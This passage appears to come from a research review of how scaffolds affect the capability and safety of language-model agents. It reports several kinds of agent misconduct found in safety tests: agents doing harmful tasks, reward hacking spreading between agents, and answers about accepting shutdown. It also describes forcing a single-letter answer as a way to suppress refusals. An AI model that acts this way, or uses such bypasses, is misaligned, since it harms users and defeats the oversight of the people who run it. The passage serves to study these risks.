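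Johnson also reports that access to a live copy of the target mattered more in XBOW's tests than access to its source code. With live access, a model can test whether an attack works instead of having to infer it from the code. Even Mythos Preview did much worse without live access. XBOW has a commercial interest in this finding because its product tests running systems, but the finding agrees with the earlier evidence that feedback makes repeated attempts far more useful.

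### Agents that coordinate

A scaffold can also run many agents together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and the same instructions. The agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could choose where to search. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents independently and told each one which part of the code to search.

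With Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. The coordinating agents used 27 million tokens, about four times the independent agents' 6.5 million. They found roughly ten vulnerabilities per million tokens, compared with roughly three for the independent agents.

Much of the coordinating group's advantage came from where it searched. About half of the vulnerabilities it found were outside the core parts of each project, while Anthropic had told the independent agents to search the core parts. Within those parts, Anthropic found that the two methods used similar numbers of tokens per vulnerability. To isolate the effect of coordination, Anthropic would need a third group of independent agents that were also free to search anywhere.

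The two groups found only 12 vulnerabilities in common, so the coordinating agents missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. The coordinating agents had built their own tools and specialised in certain kinds of flaw, which may have led them away from some of the code that the independent agents were told to search.

The choice of model also made a large difference here. Coordinating agents running Opus 4.8, a weaker model, could search freely and use a shared forum, but they found 41 vulnerabilities, far fewer than Mythos Preview's total. That was still more than the independent Mythos agents found in their assigned areas.

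Coordination can be harder still when agents depend on one another's work. In a separate test, Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together. In the largest group, agents running the older Opus 4.6 proposed 980 sets of changes but combined few of them into the finished program, often because the changes conflicted. Newer models combined most of theirs. Vulnerability searches avoid much of this difficulty because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's search.

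### Persuasion

Persuasive AI could be dangerous if someone used it to mislead large numbers of voters. A scaffold can check an exploit by running it, but to check whether a reply would change someone's mind, it needs a stand-in for the human reader.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of such a stand-in. In three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the models made. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27% (relative increases, not percentage points). Making a model larger or giving it personal information about the participant had less effect.

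One of the models was Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and open-weight. At each turn it wrote several possible replies, and a second model, which the researchers had trained to predict persuasiveness, chose which one to send. With this help, Llama 3.1 8B became at least as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much stronger model.

This is a version of repeated attempts with a verifier, though Hackenburg and colleagues class it as a form of training because the second model had to learn from data on earlier persuasive conversations. An ordinary user doesn't have such data, but once someone has trained and released a selector, other people could attach it to a small model without training anything.

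The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The more persuasive models made more factual claims in their replies, and more of those claims were wrong. A selector that scores only persuasiveness will rate a false claim as highly as an equally persuasive true one. Persuasion, a dangerous capability, and inaccuracy, a failure mode, increased together, and a test that measured only persuasion would have missed the increase in inaccuracy.

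### Biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory, some of whom had help from AI models. The help made no statistically significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and models have improved considerably since mid-2025.

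The trial tested chat models without scaffolds. Participants asked the models questions and then did the laboratory work themselves. The result therefore gives little evidence about how much a scaffold would add to a weaker model, but it does suggest a limit on how much a scaffold could help a novice. A scaffolded model could search the literature or look for mistakes in a plan, but the novice would still need the practical skill to carry out the plan.

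### Where scaffolds made up for a weaker model

Scaffolds compensated most fully for a model's weakness at the step of choosing where to look for flaws. AISLE's scanner did not need GPT-5.4-nano to judge which files mattered, because the scanner could read every file. Specialised prompts and repeated runs were often enough to spot familiar kinds of flaw, but they helped much less with flaws that required difficult reasoning, such as most of the OpenSSL cases.

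Scaffolding helped moderately with rejecting false alarms. Extra review steps shortened the lists of suspected flaws considerably, but people or stronger models still had to sort through what remained. If the model could write the test, scaffolds that ran code to confirm a flaw did better than those that only asked a model for another opinion.

Building a working exploit was the stage that depended most on the model. A model that can't build one also has more trouble with the earlier stages, because a working exploit is the most convincing proof that a flaw is real, and without it the model has to use less reliable checks. In these tests, scaffolding therefore improved weaker models' ability to find flaws, which is also useful to defenders, more clearly than their ability to carry out an attack. An attacker who already knows how to build exploits could do that stage themselves, and would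 gain more from a scaffolded cheap model than a novice would.

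## A controlled experiment on safety benchmarks

Gringras gave six models the same safety questions with and without scaffolds, to measure failure modes rather than the dangerous abilities tested in the previous section. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in the versions available in February 2026. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis in advance, collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112 of them. Most of the excluded answers, 2,000 in all, came from an older Gemini model instead of Gemini 3 Pro, so Gemini 3 Pro has results on only three of the four tests.

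### Four ways of answering and four meanings of "safe"

Each model answered each question in a single direct call and also through three scaffolds. The ReAct scaffold gave the model up to five rounds with a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the text of the question. In the critic scaffold, the same model was told to check its draft for unsafe, biased, flattering or false content, and it could revise the draft once. The map-reduce scaffold usually split the question into three parts.

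Each test has its own definition of a safe answer:

| Test | Questions | Content | Safe answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias (BBQ) | 800 | Short passages about people from different social groups | The correct option, which is "unknown" if the passage doesn't say |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 817 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | The true option |
| Flattery | 500 | Opinion questions from a user with stated views | The option that doesn't cater to the user |
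| Refusal (XSTest and OR-Bench) | 500 | 125 harmful requests and 375 harmless ones that can look harmful | Refusing the harmful requests and answering the harmless ones |

The first three tests are multiple-choice, so a program could compare each answer with a key. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the refusals.

Under these definitions, a model is "unsafe" if it gives a myth as an answer or refuses a harmless request. The scores therefore partly measure knowledge and usefulness. This makes risk harder to separate from capability, because a scaffold that makes a model worse at answering questions will also seem to make it less safe.

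### The average effects

Across all four tests, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% for ReAct, 75.0% for the critic and 68.6% for map-reduce. The unrounded rates give drops of 0.8 percentage points for both ReAct and the critic, and 7.3 for map-reduce.

Gringras also expresses the map-reduce result as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine. Dividing 1 by 0.073 gives about 14, so map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The number was 5 on the truthfulness test and 12 on the bias test, so it depends on the mix of questions, and a company's customers would ask a different mix.

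With about 15,000 answers per condition, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, as the differences for ReAct and the critic were. An equivalence test checks whether an effect is small enough to ignore. Gringras set the limit in advance at 2 points in either direction, as the smallest change that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. A scaffold passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for its effect lies within that limit. ReAct's interval was −1.2 to −0.3 and the critic's was −1.4 to −0.3, so both passed. This is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference, which can happen because a study is too small.

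But some individual tests showed larger effects than the averages. The next table shows changes in points, using only questions that the same model answered both ways. An asterisk marks a result that passed the equivalence test.

| Test | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Truthfulness | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Flattery | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
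| Refusal | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

The critic's small average effect combines a large loss on the bias benchmark with gains on the truthfulness and flattery benchmarks. On bias questions, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% when it didn't. The critic probably made the models too cautious, so that they chose "unknown" even when the passage contained the answer.

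A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls at four and changed only how strongly the instructions told the model to look for bias. The mildest version changed bias scores by less than 4 points. The strongest version lowered them in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, and "unknown" answers to questions with a clear answer rose from 9% to 32%. However, strong instructions to look for misconceptions raised truthfulness scores in all six models. The effect of a critic therefore depends heavily on what it is instructed to look for.

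The gain on refusals under map-reduce doesn't necessarily mean a lower risk of misuse, because the score combines refusals of harmless and harmful requests. GPT-5.2 refused far fewer harmless requests, 37.1% instead of 57.1%, which raised its score. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. The test has three harmless requests for every harmful one, so a scaffold that cut both refusal rates by 10 points would raise the score by 5, even though refusals of harmful requests matter most for misuse.

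### Why much of the map-reduce loss may be an artefact

For example, a passage might mention an older man and a younger man, followed by the question of which one is bad with computers. The options are the older man, the younger man and "unknown", which is correct. The splitting call receives all of this and writes sub-questions, such as what the passage shows about each man's skills. Each worker receives one sub-question without the options and answers in its own words. The final call receives those answers and the original question and must choose an option. If a worker has already named one of the men, the final call may choose the same man.

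Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs to see where the answer options were lost. The options appeared in half of the prompts to the splitting call, since not every question had them, but in only 8 of the 423 prompts to workers. The scaffold had turned most of the multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones before they reached the workers.

That change of format can alter a score even without a scaffold that splits the question. In a separate experiment, five of the models answered 220 questions both with and without options:

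| Test | With options | Without options | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Truthfulness | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| Flattery | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

So changing the format alone moved most scores by about 5 to 20 points. Part of the change may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones. The model may accept a vague answer, while a multiple-choice answer has to match the correct letter.

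The format results can't fully explain the map-reduce loss, because removing the options raised the scores for bias and truthfulness, while map-reduce lowered both. The loss more likely comes from changing the format halfway, so that the workers answer one question and the final call has to answer another. In the same experiment, a scaffold that gave three workers the entire question and then merged their answers scored almost exactly the same as a direct call, so extra calls and merging did little harm on their own.

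The most direct test put the options back. Gringras added them to every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them, and reran 100 bias questions and 100 truthfulness questions on five models:

| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
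| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

In total, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The extra note may have helped too, so the missing options may not explain the whole recovery. The result also doesn't show what caused the remaining loss, which was still 21 answers out of 200 for DeepSeek.

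A smaller comparison also suggests that the missing information caused much of the drop. On 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in this map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in one built with LangChain, a toolkit for making agents, where the workers received the original question. The 7.3-point average is therefore better evidence about splitting a task carelessly than about map-reduce in general. Few real users supply lettered options, but the same kind of split could drop a safety instruction or a fact that a worker needs.

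### What multiple-choice tests miss about refusals

Other research shows that answer format also affects refusals in much smaller models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a set of 3,668 questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Without answer options, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When given options and told to reply with a single letter, they almost never refused. Their accuracy on the questions they had previously refused was about the same as on the others.

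Adding an instruction to give only a letter to a multiple-choice prompt cut Llama's probability of refusing from about 50% to 5% on questions that it could answer correctly but usually refused without options. Inside the model, Epifantsev and colleagues found that a refusal built up gradually over many layers, while the choice of a letter formed abruptly in a few middle layers. Disabling ten components that contributed most to the letter raised the probability of a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling components didn't work in Qwen, so the explanation may not apply to other models.

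A high score on such a test shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge if asked an ordinary question. A scaffold that turns an open request into a list of options and asks a model to choose one may accidentally get the model to answer something it would otherwise have refused.

### Results by model

The table below ranks the models by the share of safe answers they gave without a scaffold. The other columns show the change in points. Gemini's starting score leaves out flattery, the test on which the other models did worst, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

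| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |

If scaffolds made weaker models especially unsafe, the models at the top of the table would have lost the most. With ReAct and the critic, the two lowest-scoring models instead gained slightly and the other four lost. This pattern didn't hold for map-reduce, where Llama 4 gained 0.9 points but DeepSeek, with the next-lowest starting score, lost nearly as much as Opus.

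These models are weaker only in that they gave fewer safe answers. Gringras tested six models, all large and from leading developers. The table is therefore evidence against a simple rule that a worse starting point means more harm from scaffolding, but it can't show how scaffolding affects a model small enough to run on a home computer.

The largest change in accuracy that Starace found with similar scaffolds was 28 points. The largest gap between scaffolds that Gringras found for one model on one safety test was 47.5 points, for DeepSeek on truthfulness. Comparing Starace's largest effect with the 0.8-point average effects therefore doesn't show that scaffolds affect capability far more than safety.

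Gringras included a rough measure of capability, 500 factual questions about AI. No scaffold significantly lowered any model's score on them, and Opus gained 10.8 points with map-reduce. For these models, map-reduce lowered measured safety but not factual recall. However, the factual questions had only two options, and a worker can answer a yes-or-no question without seeing the options. The factual scores may therefore not have been affected by the problem that lowered the bias and truthfulness scores.

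### Whether a low starting score explains the gains

The models differed most on flattery. Without a scaffold, Llama 4 resisted the user's opinion only 11.0% of the time, and Opus did so 49.0% of the time. With map-reduce, Llama 4 rose by 18.8 points and Opus fell by 16.8:

| Model | Resisted flattery, direct | With map-reduce | Change in points | Sub-questions mentioned the user's views |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
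| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | 26% of items |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | 50% |

A model's starting score limits how far it can rise or fall. Four of the five models ended up between 29.8% and 33.4%, so map-reduce may pull scores towards a common level. If it does, the starting score would largely determine the change. GPT-5.2 is the exception, since it started well above that level and still rose.

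Across all the tests, Gringras found a moderate tendency for higher starting scores to go with larger losses under map-reduce. The rank correlation across 23 combinations of model and test was −0.41, only just statistically significant (p = 0.0495). Even that overstates the evidence, because the change in score is the final score minus the starting score, so a starting score that is high partly by luck will tend to produce a loss even if the scaffold does nothing.

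The follow-up on bias showed the opposite pattern at the extremes. With the strongest instructions to look for bias, Mistral started lowest and lost the most (22.0 points), while Opus started highest and lost the least (2.3 points). Models with low starting scores therefore don't always lose less from scaffolding.

For flattery, the information that reached the workers may explain the results better. Gringras checked whether each set of sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions. Opus resisted flattery 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions mentioned them and 46.0% of the time, close to its direct score, when they didn't. For Llama 4, the figures were 12.4% with a mention and 35.8% without. Llama 4 left out the user's views on about three-quarters of the questions, and Opus on about half.

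So careless splitting may have helped Llama 4 here by hiding from the workers what the user wanted to hear. On the bias and truthfulness tests, dropping information in the same way did harm. The evidence is only suggestive, because the questions that mentioned the user's views may have differed in other ways, and the final call always received the full question.

### Limits of the experiment

All four tests measure proxies for serious harm. Gringras did not test help with weapons, cyberattacks, deception of developers or any other route to catastrophe. Choosing the wrong option in a passage about two strangers may have little to do with how a system behaves when it controls a company's computers.

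The scaffolds were simple too. ReAct had no access to the web or to outside files, and the model used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. The small effect measured for ReAct is therefore mostly the effect of asking a model to reason in a certain format. A setting error also limited the scaffolded answers to half the planned length, and most of the empty answers that Gringras excluded had reached that limit.

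Results from agents with working tools suggest that the scaffold matters, though less than the model. *OpenART* (2026), which tested 75 combinations of scaffold and model, attributes 25.2% of the variation in successful attacks to the scaffold and 73.6% to the model. Gringras attributes only 0.5% of variation to the scaffold and 1.5% to the model, but these are shares of the variation among individual answers, most of which no factor explained. In both studies, the model accounted for about three times as much variation as the scaffold.

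One person ran the experiment and built the software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. An earlier Claude model had written the flattery questions. Either choice could have raised or lowered Opus's scores in ways that are hard to detect. With Opus excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points, and the effects of ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant. Gringras published the code and says another team should repeat the experiment with software built using a different model.

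Scoring errors can also distort results. Detecting refusals by keyword rather than with a judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a side test of commercial toolkits, the scoring program counted the word "I" as a lettered option. Fixing this reduced an apparent 48-point gap between two toolkits to 15 points, still twice the average map-reduce effect.

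### Designing scaffolds for safety

Nobody had optimised these scaffolds for safety, and deliberate design can raise or lower a model's safety score much more than they did. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write scaffolds for GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model whose weights stayed fixed. The search began with seven human-designed scaffolds, including debate and self-review. In each of 20 rounds, Claude altered or combined the best ones to make ten more. The search favoured scaffolds that did well on both a capability test and a set of harmful prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.

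Of the seven original scaffolds, the safest responded safely to 40.8% of the harmful prompts. Rosser and Foerster ran the search three times, each with a different capability test, and chose the best overall scaffold from each run:

| Capability test | Safe responses | Capability score | Best original capability score | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading (DROP) | 86.0% | 62.0 | 78.0 | 83.6% |
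| General knowledge (MMLU) | 84.4% | 84.0 | 81.6 | 76.0% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 49.2% | 36.8 | 32.4 | 86.8% |

The paper reports that safety improved by an average of 79.4% relative to the 40.8% starting point. This is an average gain of 32 percentage points, nearly all of it from two of the runs. The paper also says that capability held steady or improved, but the reading run's scaffold scored 16 points below the best original one. In the general-knowledge run, helpfulness fell about 10 points below that of the original scaffolds.

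Rosser and Foerster found that some scaffolds could score well on safety by answering "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their subject. One reached 95.2% on safety, but its helpfulness fell to 49.6%. The researchers excluded these scaffolds when choosing the best ones, but a developer who measured only safety would have picked one.

They also reversed the search to reward both capability and unsafe answers. The most harmful scaffold it found gave unsafe answers 81.6% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the worst original one. That difference is within the margin of error, so it only weakly supports the paper's suggestion that scaffolding is more likely to weaken a model's defences than to strengthen them. The most capable scaffold from the same search gave unsafe answers only 26.0% of the time, so high capability did not require low safety.

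When the search rewarded capability alone, safety was 8 and 40 points higher in two runs and 12 points lower in the third, compared with the best original scaffold on the same capability test. Some of this may be noise, because one of the original scaffolds gave 18% safe answers in the first experiment and apparently about 54% in the reverse one, a difference far larger than the stated margins of error can explain.

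*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports a similar search for scaffolds that write code, with the code scored separately on whether it worked and whether it was secure. An agent given feedback only on whether its code worked tended to stop once the code looked finished, without adding protections such as checks on the size of incoming data. Searching for both goals together raised the working-code score by 13.3 points and the security score by 20.0, but these gains were measured on the same tasks used to select the scaffolds. Searching for security alone favoured scaffolds that improved security on tasks the agent then failed to solve.

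## Misconduct by agents, in tests and in recorded incidents

A scaffold that connects a model to a file system, an email account or a payment service lets the model act on its misjudgements. Without a scaffold, a model can give bad advice about deleting files but can't delete them. Gringras's benchmarks consisted of questions and could not measure harmful actions, so other researchers have built simulated workplaces and given agents tasks that can go wrong.

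Most of these tests run every model in a single scaffold, so they can't show how much of the misconduct comes from the scaffold. A few studies change part of the scaffold while keeping the model the same.

### Unsafe use of tools

*Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 2,000 cases, most with simulated tools. In one case, a user asks for the current infection rate. One tool returns a false figure of 50%, and another can check whether a claim is correct. An agent fails if it passes on the figure without checking it. Agents can also fail by turning off every fire alarm, or by emailing "John" without finding out which John the user means. A small model trained on 4,000 human-labelled runs judged whether each run was safe.

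None of the 16 models behaved safely in more than 60% of cases. Claude 3 Opus did best (59.8%) and Qwen2.5-7B did worst (18.8%). The table shows the three families in which larger models were consistently safer. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Model | Safe, all cases | Safe, cases with tools | Safe, cases without tools | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
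| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.9% | 9.9% | 58.6% | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.2% | 21.2% | 69.8% | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 35.4% | 24.0% | 79.6% | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18.8% | 13.5% | 38.9% | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.9% | 24.4% | 60.6% | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 37.3% | 28.6% | 71.0% | 42.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.2% | 20.5% | 72.5% | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 36.9% | 72.5% | 35.6 |

The sets with and without tools contain different cases, so the last column does not isolate the effect of giving a model tools. The cases without tools mostly ask for harmful text, often in wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, while the cases with tools are mostly ordinary-looking tasks with a hidden danger. Even setting that aside, the difference does not consistently grow as models get weaker. It is larger for the bigger Qwen models than for the smaller ones, but smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-4o mini.

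Size isn't the only thing that matters either. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, scored 55.1%, well above GPT-4o.

Zhang and colleagues trace the failures to two weaknesses. Some agents used tools incorrectly, for example by ordering the wrong quantity. Others used a tool correctly but overlooked the harm it would do. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes of the first kind, which may explain part of the trend in the table. The safer agents were about as helpful as the less safe ones on tasks that could be done safely, so they weren't simply refusing to work.

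The team also added a list of ten common failures to the instructions and warned the models to avoid them. This did little for weaker models such as Qwen2.5-7B and helped GPT-4o somewhat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed below 70% even with a longer version that included examples. A scaffold's safety features can therefore help stronger models more than weaker ones, as some elaborate scaffolds did in the capability experiments.

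Newer benchmarks are more realistic. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) runs 580 scenarios on software that companies use to build agents, such as LangChain, and argues that safety has not kept pace with capability. The ranking above is compatible with this, since even its safest agent failed two cases in five. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), no single benchmark yet measures how often agents finish tasks both safely and correctly while also testing whether the results carry over to other agent designs.

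### Weaker agents that fail before they do harm

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models in the open-source scaffold OpenHands. The agents had a real web browser, command line and file system inside a sealed environment, and could exchange messages with simulated colleagues and customers. In one of the 356 tasks, a fired employee asks the agent to make a company's private code repository public, and several models did so.

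The researchers measured safety in two ways. After each run, a program checked the files, databases and websites for a specific kind of harm caused by the agent. A separate model, GPT-4.1, read the transcript and judged whether the agent had tried to do anything unsafe, even if it failed.

In the table below, the first two results columns cover only runs in which the agent reached the dangerous part of the task. The last column combines the second and third to estimate how often the program found harm across all tasks.

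| Model | Judged unsafe | Program found harm | Never reached the danger | Harm found, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 52.6% | 52.2% | 34.8% | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1% | 49.1% | 39.7% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2% | 32.9% | 40.3% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 32.6% | 45.0% | 18% |
| o3-mini | 72.7% | 32.3% | 43.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.2% | 32.4% | 46.3% | 17% |
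| DeepSeek R1 | 62.8% | 32.8% | 48.9% | 17% |

The two measures rank the models differently. The judge rated GPT-5 and the two Claude models safer than the rest. But the program found harm in about half of the relevant runs with GPT-5 and Sonnet 4, and in only a third with the others. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 also completed the most tasks correctly. The weaker agents probably caused less harm because they often tried something unsafe and then failed to finish it. Many never got that far, because they could not log in to a website or download a file.

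A scaffold that helps a weak model log in, recover from errors and finish its work would remove these accidental protections, so harm could rise even if the model were no more prone to misbehave. Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test this, since they used only one scaffold and had no results for the models without a scaffold.

The ranking is more reliable than the rates. Two experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and considered 72% unsafe, while GPT-4.1 flagged only 36%. Compared with GPT-4.1, the experts also found half as many runs that had failed before reaching the danger, so the last two columns are rough.

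Training a model to refuse harmful requests gave little protection when the request was harmless. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 30% of relevant runs when the user was openly malicious and in 86% when the user meant no harm. In the latter case, the easiest way to finish the task was often unsafe. For instance, GPT-4o wrote a secret access key directly into a program's code, where other people could read it.

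### Openly harmful requests

In *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) tested how agents respond to requests for plainly criminal or abusive acts, such as fraud or harassment. They wrote 110 tasks, each requiring two to eight simulated tools, and expanded them to 440 by varying the level of detail and adding hints. An agent gets credit for each part of the task it completes, so an incompetent attempt scores low even if the agent never refuses.

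Every task also has a harmless counterpart on the same subject. This makes the benchmark unusually useful here, because it measures ordinary and harmful ability on similar work. These are some of the results for plain requests, with no attempt to get around the models' safeguards:

| Model | Refused | Harmful tasks, overall score | Harmful tasks, score when not refusing | Harmless tasks, score when not refusing |
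| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.8% | 62.2% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.0% | 62.5% | 77.5% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% | 3.1% | 40.6% | 42.7% |

When these models did not refuse, they did harmful tasks about as well as harmless ones. The tasks a model is willing to do may be milder than the ones it refuses, and Llama's score is based on very few such tasks. Still, the pattern suggests that if a scaffold makes a model better at multi-step work, it will improve harmful multi-step work by a similar amount, unless it also changes how often the model refuses.

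Among the three OpenAI models, the weaker ones refused less but were also less able to do the work. These differences partly cancelled out, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher harm score than GPT-4o. Small models don't always refuse less, though. Llama 3.1 8B refused nearly everything, which suggests differences in training. Fine-tuning can remove that protection from an open-weight model.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also came close to comparing bare models with agents. They rewrote tasks from eight of the 11 categories as chat requests that a model could answer in one reply without tools, then gave both versions to four models. GPT-4o refused 72.7% of the chat requests but only 50.0% of the agent tasks. Three Claude models also refused more often in chat, by about 7 percentage points each, or only a handful of tasks. The two versions were similar but not identical, so the rewriting may explain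 some of the difference.

Other research suggests that good behaviour in chat does not always carry over to agent tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to cheat during training and become more broadly misaligned. According to Gringras's summary, safety training based on human feedback did not prevent this misalignment once the models moved from chat to agent tasks.

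Small changes to the scaffold's instructions can raise refusals too. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added a ReAct-style instruction, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 48.9% to 61.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 85.2% to 93.2%. A direct instruction to refuse malicious requests raised GPT-4o's rate more, to 82.6%, but Mistral Large 2's rose from 1.1% to only 32.7%.

ReAct lowered the refusal score in Gringras's experiment, but that score also penalised refusals of harmless requests. The two results could be consistent if ReAct makes models more cautious about everything.

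### Longer reasoning

Scaffolds often give a model more time to reason, which could lead it to notice a danger or to reason its way to something harmful. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, varied how long models reasoned before answering questions about risky attitudes. On questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the accepting answer 60% of the time with no extended reasoning and 47% of the time with the longest reasoning.

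OpenAI's o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1 hardly changed. Most results on the other safety questions were flat or too noisy to interpret. A model's written answers about being switched off may also have little connection to how it would act as an agent, and Sonnet 4 often wrote that the preference it described might not be real.

The same paper's finding about accuracy may matter more for agents. When the team added irrelevant mathematics to very simple counting questions, Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of them right with brief reasoning but only 85% to 90% with long reasoning, because it kept returning to the irrelevant material. An agent's transcript is full of such material. In the tests by Vijayvargiya and colleagues, tasks that involved web browsing had some of the highest rates of unsafe behaviour, and the researchers suspect that long web pages distracted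 the agents.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, studied harmful requests. They took reasoning models of different sizes from the DeepSeek R1 family and either prevented them from reasoning, let them reason normally, or kept them reasoning after they tried to stop. The table shows the share of safe responses to 60 harmful requests:

| Model | No reasoning | Normal reasoning | Forced longer reasoning |
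| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-1.5B | 95.3% | 24.7% | 30.3% |
| R1-7B | 99.3% | 35.3% | 45.0% |
| R1-14B | 100% | 58.0% | 83.3% |
| R1-32B | 100% | 58.7% | 85.7% |
| R1-70B | 100% | 60.0% | 88.3% |

In this study, models were safest with no reasoning and least safe with the normal amount. Forcing them to reason for longer than normal recovered some of the lost safety, 6 points for the smallest model and 28 for the largest. Extra computation helped the stronger models more, as it did on AISI's hardest tasks. The results only partly support Gringras, who cites the study as evidence that longer reasoning makes models less safe.

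Part of the drop comes from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues scored the reasoning together with the answer, so a model that wrote something harmful while thinking and then refused could count as unsafe. In a breakdown of responses to the full set of requests, 22% had harmful reasoning followed by a refusal. A model that doesn't reason can't fail in this way. The study also used single exchanges, so it can't show whether an agent would act on its harmful reasoning.

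### Cheating that spreads between agents

Some misconduct requires more than one agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, that tested whether agents learn reward hacking from one another. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by having the program return the wrong answer that the test expected. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

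Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. In the team experiments, the scaffold gave each agent a file of its teammates' earlier programs and labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. The cheating rate was 94% among agents that saw a cheating program labelled "accepted" and 4% among those that saw only honest programs. The model's weights were the same throughout, so these results are much stronger evidence about scaffolding than the single-scaffold benchmarks.

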